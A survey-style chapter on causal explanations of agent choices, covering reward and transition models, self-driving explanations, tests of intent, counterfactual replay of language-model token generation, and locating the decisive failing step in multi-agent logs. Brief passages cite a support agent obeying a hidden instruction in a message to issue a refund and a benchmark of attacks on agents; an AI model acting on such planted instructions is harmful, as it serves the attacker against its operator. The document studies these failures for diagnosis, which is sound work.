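Explaining a choice requires a causal model in which the choice is the outcome. Nashed and colleagues build such models from the calculation that produces the agent's policy. They use two models because changing the agent's situation is different from changing its view of the world.

The model for situations keeps the policy fixed. Its variables are the features of the state, such as position and battery level. Together, these features determine the state, which determines the action. Changing a feature shows what the same policy would do in a different state.

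The model for the agent's view of the world treats rewards and transition probabilities as variables. Its equations are those an ideal planner solves. The value V(s) of a state s is the highest expected reward the agent can collect from there:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent picks the action that attains the maximum. An intervention on a reward changes the values that depend on it, and may change the choice. Influence in this model runs backward in time, from the rewards the agent expects later to the action it takes now.

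Nashed and colleagues apply the 2001 and 2005 definitions of a cause, but not the modified one, and mostly consider deterministic policies. Under both definitions, a feature or reward is a cause of the action if changing it makes the agent act differently, either alone or together with other changes (the contingency) that would not alter the action by themselves. Each candidate gets a score based on the share of tested changes that alter the action, divided by one plus the size of the contingency, similar to Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

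### Why did the robot go left?

The example is a robot in a grid with four goals. At a junction, going left leads towards goal 2 with probability 0.6 and goal 1 with probability 0.4. Going right leads towards goal 3 with probability 0.99 and goal 4 with probability 0.01. The robot goes left.

Suppose goals 1 to 4 are worth 80, 80, 70 and 100. Ignoring discounting and the small cost of moving, going left is worth 80 and going right is worth 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 100 = 70.3, so the robot goes left. The 0.01 chance of reaching goal 4 is a cause of this choice. If that chance were p, going right would be worth 70 + 30p, which exceeds 80 when p is above 1/3. About two-thirds of the possible values of p would have sent the robot right, which agrees with the published score of 0.66. The split between goals 1 and 2 is not a cause, because both are worth 80.

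Other rewards and other candidate variables give different answers at the same junction.

| Worth of goals 1 to 4 | Reward for a repair | Variables tested | Causes of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 70, 100 | −1 | Transition probabilities | The chance of reaching goal 4 by going right |
| 80, −50, −40, 100 | −1 | Transition probabilities | The chances on both sides |
| 80, −50, −40, 100 | −1 | Rewards | The worth of goals 1 and 3 |
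| 80, −50, −40, 100 | +2 | Rewards | The worth of goal 3 |
| 80, −50, −40, 100 | +2 | State features | The robot's position, and the lack of a service point there |

The rows about rewards show how this can help a designer. When repairs earn a reward of 2, the robot goes left to reach a service point, where it repairs itself over and over and never visits goal 1. Goal 1 is therefore no longer among the causes of going left, although one would expect it to be, since it is worth 80. Someone who only saw the robot turn left would not discover this flaw in the rewards.

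The last row is harder to interpret. The method finds that the lack of a service point was a cause by keeping the robot at the same coordinates and adding a service point there, which may produce a state the robot could never encounter. The policy still specifies an action for that state, but the robot may never have tested it.

Nashed and colleagues also want explanations that refer to future states, but they can't simply intervene on the value of such a state, because the changed value would no longer satisfy the equation for V. So they rank future states by how much of the current value comes from paths through them. At the junction with the less attractive goals, this ranking favours the path to goal 1, even though the agent is more likely to reach goal 2. The ranking is a heuristic, and the top-ranked state may not be a cause of the choice.

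### Exact and sampled answers

The exact method works for decision processes with a fixed number of steps. For processes that can run forever, Nashed and colleagues ignore states beyond a chosen horizon and remove links that would make the causal graph circular. Large models need further shortcuts, such as limiting the size of the contingency or varying a single slipping probability for a whole grid instead of a separate one for each square.

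The main algorithm, MeanRESP, can also sample candidates, contingencies and alternative values. Any candidate with a positive score is a cause, because the sampler has found a change that satisfies the definition. Sampling can miss a given cause, but the probability of this after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the cause's true score. For a cause with a score of 0.1, the probability that 50 samples miss it is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

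The choice of definition also affects which causes rank highest. In four simulated environments, the researchers compared the top-ranked causes under the 2001 definition, the 2005 definition and a Shapley-value method. The lists differed by about 10–20% on average, and there is no independent standard for judging which is right.

The explanations are best justified for an agent that calculates values from rewards and transition probabilities. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning may contain no such quantities. Nashed and colleagues say that questions about rewards or transitions then have no useful answer, which leaves only questions about which state features changed the network's output.

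### Causal models of the world around the agent

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) had already tried to explain trained agents of this kind in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their agent plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. To explain its choices, they use an *action influence model*, a causal graph of the game in which each link is labelled with the action that activates it. For example, the number of barracks affects the number of soldiers only when the agent trains soldiers. The researchers drew the graph by hand and used regression to learn its equations from the games the agent played during training.

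To explain an action, the method starts at the variable that the action changes, follows the links to the rewards, and reports the beginning and end of this chain. To explain why the agent did not take some other action, it compares two chains. For example, a user might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the best number according to the model is three. The program therefore outputs the explanation that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

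This describes what depots are good for in the game, which may not be why the network built one. The chain depends on the graph and the current state of the game but not on the policy. Two agents that build a depot in the same position therefore get the same explanation, even if one builds depots at fixed intervals whatever the enemy does. The researchers did check whether the learned equations could predict the agent's next action. The predictions were correct 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions. High accuracy suggests that the agent behaves as if it were pursuing the goals in the graph, at least in the situations tested.

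Later work tried to remove the need for a hand-drawn graph. Nashed and colleagues derive the graph from the decision process. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) use no fixed graph in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, CEMA, needs only a program that can simulate how a scene might continue. They tested it on a self-driving car.

In one scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car moves to the left lane. A passenger asks why. CEMA answers in four steps:

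1. Rewind the scene to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 continuations, in which the other vehicles may have different destinations and take different paths. Note in which of them the car changes lanes.
3. Compare the average rewards with and without a lane change. The largest difference is in the time to reach the destination, so the car changed lanes to arrive sooner.
4. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles do. The features with the largest weights become the causes, here that the other vehicle was slower and braking.

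The last step follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people imagine alternative worlds and pick as causes the events that correlate most strongly with the outcome. Because this step relies on correlation, it can pick out a feature that didn't influence the decision. For example, a vehicle that is about to turn right also brakes, so turning and braking both predict the car's lane change, even if the car's planner responds only to the braking.

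CEMA is closer to the agent's own reasoning than an action influence model is, because the car's planner chooses the car's actions in the simulations. CEMA could therefore explain the same lane change differently if the car had a different planner. The simulations use fresh random draws, which would be a serious limitation in explaining a particular crash. This matters less for explaining a choice, since the planner chooses by simulating possible futures.

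In four test scenes, CEMA's answers agreed with explanations by the experts who designed the planner. CEMA identified the same main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues added irrelevant vehicles, up to a total of 20 in the lane-change scene, and when they reduced the number of simulations.

### Do explanations help people predict the agent?

One way to test an explanation is to see whether people who receive it can better predict what the agent will do next. Madumal and colleagues ran this test with 120 participants in four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the game and could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They earned two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

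| Explanations received | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| Causal, with finer-grained actions | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

Participants without explanations scored barely more than the 8 points they would have earned by answering "I don't know" every time. The causal group scored significantly higher than the groups given no explanations or only the relevant variables. The group given the version with finer-grained actions did not, which suggests that more detail is not always better. In half of the new clips, the agent's behaviour followed a chain that participants had already seen. The other half required them to combine several chains, and they did slightly worse on these.

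Participants rated causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than lists of relevant variables. However, those given causal explanations did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, and trust in the agent did not differ significantly between groups. These ratings alone would not have shown that prediction improved. People could also rate a fluent explanation highly without becoming better at predicting.

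The larger studies of the newer methods cannot rule this out, because they measured only opinions. Nashed and colleagues showed about 200 people clips of a simulated car on a highway and asked them to rank seven explanations of each manoeuvre by how well they would help someone understand it. Participants preferred the causal method's explanations to those of an older heuristic method for state features, rewards and transitions. They ranked explanations based on current features or future states highest.

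People may prefer the causal explanations partly because they are more complete. In one example, the heuristic explanation for a car's move to the right was only that it had been in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Comparing explanations with the same number of reasons would show whether people value the causal analysis itself.

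In a second study of about 200 people, Nashed and colleagues told half of the participants that they were passengers and the other half that they could take over the driving. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations about future states. Participants most often "somewhat agreed" that an explanation increased their trust and understanding.

To compare CEMA with people, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 participants to explain the car's behaviour in their own words, and 200 others to rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers did not mark which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22 points and significant. The people who wrote the explanations were not driving experts and could not inspect the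 planner, so this is a modest standard.

Half of the raters reported their trust in self-driving cars before reading the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, though still low. Since everyone read both human and computer-generated explanations, this increase can't be credited to CEMA alone. Raters who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the cars more, but they may have been more favourable towards self-driving cars to begin with.

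### Evidence of intent

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether an agent was trying to bring the event about. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, answer by comparing the agent's policy with the policies that make the event most and least likely. Let P_π(s) be the probability of reaching the event from state s under the agent's policy, and let P_max(s) and P_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities under any reasonable policy. They define two quantities:

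- The **scope of agency** is σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s), which measures how much the agent's choices could affect the event.
- The **intention-quotient** is ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / σ(s). It is 1 if the agent acts in the way best suited to bringing about the event, and 0 if it acts in the way best suited to avoiding it.

For a whole run, they average the quotient over the states visited, giving more weight to states with more scope. The weighting matters because the quotient can be extreme even when the agent's choice makes little difference to the probability of the outcome. Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.4 chance of failure by the bridge and 0.3 by road. If it takes the bridge, its quotient is 1, as if it were trying to fail, but its scope of agency is only 0.1, which is too small to support that conclusion.

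In the main example, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck had blocked the view. The researchers draw no conclusion unless the average scope is at least 0.5. They then count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. In the recorded run, the car's quotient was 0.73 and the scope was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to avoid the collision.

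The method then generates similar runs that also end in a collision, varying how slippery the road is, whether the truck is there and how cautiously the pedestrian behaves. It continues until the averages support a conclusion or it reaches a limit, here 100 runs. The researchers compared three driving policies this way.

| Policy | Runs analysed | Quotient | Scope | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
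| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

All these probabilities are interventional, so the method needs no assumption about the causal mechanism, though it does need an accurate model of the environment. Its results describe how the policy behaves in scenes like this one, but they don't establish that the car's choices caused this collision.

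The biggest difficulty is telling intent from indifference. Suppose the most careful car would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.1 and a car aiming at the pedestrian would do so with probability 0.8. A car that simply drives fast and ignores pedestrians might hit the pedestrian with probability 0.7. Its quotient would be 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, well above the threshold, although it was only trying to arrive early. Investigators would need scenes in which hitting the pedestrian requires a detour or a delay, which a car trying to hit someone would accept and a reckless car would not. The variations in the experiment were not designed to test this difference.

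An agent may also be wrong about its surroundings. A robot that takes a dangerous bridge because its map marks the bridge as safe will look as if it is trying to fail. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe an agent's beliefs, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intent.

### When the policy is random

Some choices have no further explanation. The walking robot tosses a fair coin to choose between a slow and a fast step, but only when it is steady. If it takes a fast step, someone who knows this policy can already infer that it was steady, so by EX4 its steadiness does not explain the step. The only other thing that determines the step is the coin. In the causal translation of a decision process, the coin is part of the noise, and Halpern and Pearl allow only endogenous variables in explanations. They therefore accept that some events are inexplicable.

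A modeller could add an endogenous variable for the coin. Halpern and Pearl note that people often create explanations by naming an unknown factor, as when they attribute events to gods or give a cluster of symptoms a medical name. But naming the coin doesn't help explain the fast step, because anyone who knows the policy and sees that step also knows how the coin landed.

A complete log does not provide a reason either. Suppose the robot's program draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes a fast step if the number is above 0.5. If the log shows 0.7, the number was a but-for cause of the fast step. But a program that takes a fast step when the number is *below* 0.5 has the same policy, and with that program 0.7 would have led to a slow step. The number therefore determined the choice without being a consideration in favour of walking fast.

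When a policy is random, we can still explain the probabilities of its actions. Nashed and colleagues suggest asking why an action's probability is above or below some threshold. If the robot takes a fast step with probability 0.5 on dry ground and 0.1 on ice, dry ground explains why a fast step was as likely as a slow one. Nothing beyond the probabilities explains why the robot took the fast step this time.

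## Counterfactual replay of language-model agents

When the agent is a language model, much of the randomness in a run comes from its own program. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and code called the sampler draws one using a random-number generator. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. An engineer can record the generator's numbers and use them again, which is not possible with physical chance events such as a gust of wind.

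Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write this process as a structural causal model:

Dᵢ = f_D(Sᵢ₋₁), Tᵢ = f_T(Dᵢ, Uᵢ), Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ.

Sᵢ is the text after i tokens, Dᵢ the list of probabilities, Tᵢ the next token and Uᵢ the noise. The neural network supplies f_D and the sampler supplies f_T. Making an edit and recomputing everything after it with the recorded noise shows what the model would have written after that edit.

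### Three tokens and two samplers

Suppose a language model directs the delivery robot and has a vocabulary of three tokens, "bridge", "road" and "wait". Its prompt contains a weather report, which was calm in the recorded run. The sampler is the Gumbel-max model, which adds separate noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest score.

| Token | Probability, calm | Probability, gusts | Recorded noise | Score, calm | Score, gusts |
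|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.29 | −1.21 |
| road | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| wait | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.01 | −0.09 |

The model wrote "bridge". With the same noise and a report of gusts, it would have written "wait".

Suppose the sampler used the interval recipe, with the tokens in the table's order, and drew 0.35. This is below 0.5, so the model again wrote "bridge". With a report of gusts, "bridge" covers the interval up to 0.2 and "road" covers the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, so the model would have written "road" on the same draw.

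If nobody recorded the noise, it has to be inferred from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* does this token by token with the top-down method described earlier and draws new noise for any tokens beyond the end of the original text. For the robot's model, the probabilities after a report of gusts are as follows.

| Method | bridge | road | wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New run | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
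| Gumbel-max, given "bridge" | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Intervals in the order bridge, road, wait, given "bridge" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Intervals in the order bridge, wait, road, given "bridge" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

The samplers all produce a given token with the same probability, but anyone who can read a language model's sampling code can find out which one the model uses. As with a simulator's stored seed, though, the counterfactual answer may reflect only the order in which a programmer listed the options.

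### Replaying longer texts

A real vocabulary is so large that storing a noise value for every token at every step is impractical. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random-number generator at each step and regenerate the noise when they need it. Each state takes up 16 integers in a common software library. Reusing the original seed isn't enough, because a rerun that starts after the edit would give its first new token the noise used for the first token of the original run.

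In one test, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends in tears. The researchers then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when the model sampled with fresh noise, but when it reused the noise recorded from the original run, the story followed the original up to the sighting of the island. Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. The name seems irrelevant to the plot, but changing it altered the probabilities enough to reverse the ending.

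Across 4,000 edited answers to users' questions, replays with recorded noise stayed closer to the original wording than new runs did. This was true of both Gumbel-max and the interval recipe, but replays with Gumbel-max stayed closer.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* applies the method to changes in the model itself. The researchers altered the weights of a small model, GPT2-XL, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 texts in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The museum was in Rome in 54.6% of the replays and still in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed, such as the museum's founder in one text, from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Even replays of unrelated sentences differed from the originals by 10–15%, so the alteration was less precise than intended.

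Replaying an agent with the same noise for each token doesn't necessarily preserve the meaning of its action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we replay the choice with a lion instead. The noise inferred from the bear scene favours the token "2", but option 2 is now to face the animal, so the agent's earlier caution makes a reckless action more likely. Pona and colleagues instead classify actions by meaning, such as cautious or brave, reason counterfactually about the class, and then choose an action that fits it. This kept the meaning more consistent in tests on a text game, biographies and Reddit comments. The method is a sensible way to describe an agent's tendencies, but it doesn't show what the program would have written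 with its actual noise.

### The decisive step

Many systems now combine several language-model agents, for example one that plans, one that browses the web and one that writes code. When such a system fails, its developers want to work out from a long log which agent went wrong, and where. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this task as finding the earliest step responsible for the failure.

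The standard benchmark, Who&When (2025), consists of failed runs in which human annotators marked the decisive step and the agent that took it. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as decisive if replacing the agent's incorrect action with a correct one would have led to success, and the task is to find the earliest such step. Language models that read the logs at first identified this step with an accuracy of about 14% at best, according to *Causal Agent Replay*. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the benchmark's harder half from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance in the prompt.

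They also found that the labels were part of the problem. Of the 29 cases they reviewed, 14 had an uncertain label. In some, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 found the marked step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Newer models are probably better at analysing logs, but that doesn't correct labels that mark the wrong step.

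The definition applies a but-for test to a single step, and also requires that the replacement be correct and that no earlier step pass the test. Like any but-for test, it can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a search agent reports a hotel price of 20 euros instead of 90, and a checking agent, which can only pass a price on or divide it by ten, passes it on. Had the search agent reported 90, the checker would have taken that for a typing error and quoted 9. Changing the checker's action instead would turn 20 into 2. The run fails either way, so it has no decisive step. Under Halpern's modified definition, the search agent's mistake is a cause, because one can hold the checker's action fixed while correcting the price. The revised definition for agents that react to one another gives the same result.

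When several steps pass the test, picking the earliest is only a convention. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent decides to issue the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Changing either the decision or the call that issued the refund would have prevented it, so both are but-for causes and therefore actual causes. A developer will usually want to fix the decision, but the definition of a cause doesn't single it out.

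### Editing a step and running on

Reading a log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from a collection of attacks on agents. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% arrived through the responses of online services, but 84.6% of the tasks were built to deliver attacks that way, so the first figure is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

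Several methods therefore change a step and run the system again. In *DoVer*, a language model splits the log into attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, and writes a corrected plan or instruction. *DoVer* then restores the system's saved state at that step and runs it three times with the correction. A proposed fault counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little or no progress. On three sets of web-based tasks, 15% to 35% of proposed faults were validated and 14% to 24% were refuted. The other 29% to 67% were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the correction. In one case, the browsing agent had no way to scroll to the bottom of a page.

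*CausalFlow* (2026) similarly scores steps by whether replacing them turns failure into success, and then looks for the smallest edit that works. *REFLECT* feeds the result of the rerun back into the diagnosis. Other work uses replay to produce labelled data. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, replays the beginning of successful runs exactly and then inserts one error, producing 12,326 failed runs in which the error is known. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on runs labelled by replay and inserted faults, and reports that this model beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18%. Inserted errors give cleaner labels than human judgement, though they may be easier to spot than agents' own mistakes.

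A successful edit is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *DoVer* found that several different edits could each repair the same run. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites work by other researchers showing that predicting failures accurately doesn't guarantee interventions that help.

*Causal Agent Replay* keeps the steps before step k and reruns the same model from step k many times, instead of writing a correction. This also redraws every later step, which makes the effect of step k hard to isolate. Suppose only step 2 of three matters, and the model errs there with probability 0.3. Redrawing step 1 lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, because it redraws step 2 as well. The method therefore selects the *latest* step with a statistically clear effect, which here is step 2.

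This rule finds the last step at which the run could have been saved, which may not be the step where it went wrong. The result can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose step 3 is a check that catches the error one time in ten. With 10 reruns, the effect of redrawing step 3 is almost never clear, so the method selects step 2. With 100 reruns, the effect is usually clear, and the method selects step 3 for the same run.

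### What a rerun measures, and how many it takes

Reruns with fresh randomness estimate an interventional probability, which is how often the system would succeed from this point after the edit. This estimate needs to be compared with the success rate of unedited reruns, which may also succeed by luck. *DoVer*'s two-out-of-three rule counts only edited runs. If unedited reruns succeed 30% of the time, a useless edit passes the rule with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22. The table covers better edits. Its last column gives the number of reruns needed in each group, edited and unedited, to detect the difference in success rate 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

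| Success without the edit | Success with it | Chance of passing two out of three | Reruns needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 22% | no difference to detect |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 35% | 356 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 65% | 42 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 90% | 15 |

Three reruns are thus enough to find promising repairs, but not to establish a cause. Testing every step of a 50-step run would take 4,200 reruns, because each step needs 42 reruns with the edit and its own 42 without it. Even then, about one edit with no real effect would appear to help by chance.

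Even unlimited reruns cannot show whether the edit would have prevented the failure in the recorded run. In the third row, the probability of failure is 0.7 without the edit and 0.4 with it. The chance that the edit would have prevented this failure is therefore between 0.43 and 0.86, by the limits derived for the bridge and the road.

Reusing the recorded noise could give a definite answer if the engineer also controls every other source of randomness. But in long runs, the pairing of noise with tokens becomes arbitrary. If the edit makes the next message ten tokens longer, every later token gets noise that was recorded for a different token. The engineer can instead restart the stored noise at each message, but this may give a different result. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves shared noise to future work because the original and edited texts diverge.

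### When the world cannot be reset

A rerun also has to start from the state the system was actually in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states, using tools that failed at random and a fixed script in place of the language model. They restored each state into five processes with the same seed. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out how far the program had advanced through its random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original.

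The script retried failed calls, so the final grade never changed in this experiment, and a test that measured only success would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method that reports how often its restored runs match the original. They propose that any claim about why an agent failed include this measurement and an unedited control. This is reasonable when developers run everything themselves, but harder with models hosted by a provider. The output of hosted models can vary even without random sampling, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the computer is handling at the same time.

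Editing only what the agent reads can also make its log inconsistent with its environment. If an agent deleted a file at step 3, an engineer can remove the deletion from the log, but the file is still gone. The agent then continues in a situation that could not have arisen. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the engineer must also restore the environment, including the file, to its state before step 3.

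An agent's run is hard to replay exactly because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and websites may change, for example by showing different prices the next day. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. Stored copies of web pages work as long as the agent requests the same pages after the edit, but an edit that changes its behaviour will often lead it to a page nobody saved. Developers can instead run the edited and unedited versions side by side on the current web. This gives a fair estimate of whether the edit helps now, but neither version will reproduce the original failure if it depended on a page that has since changed.
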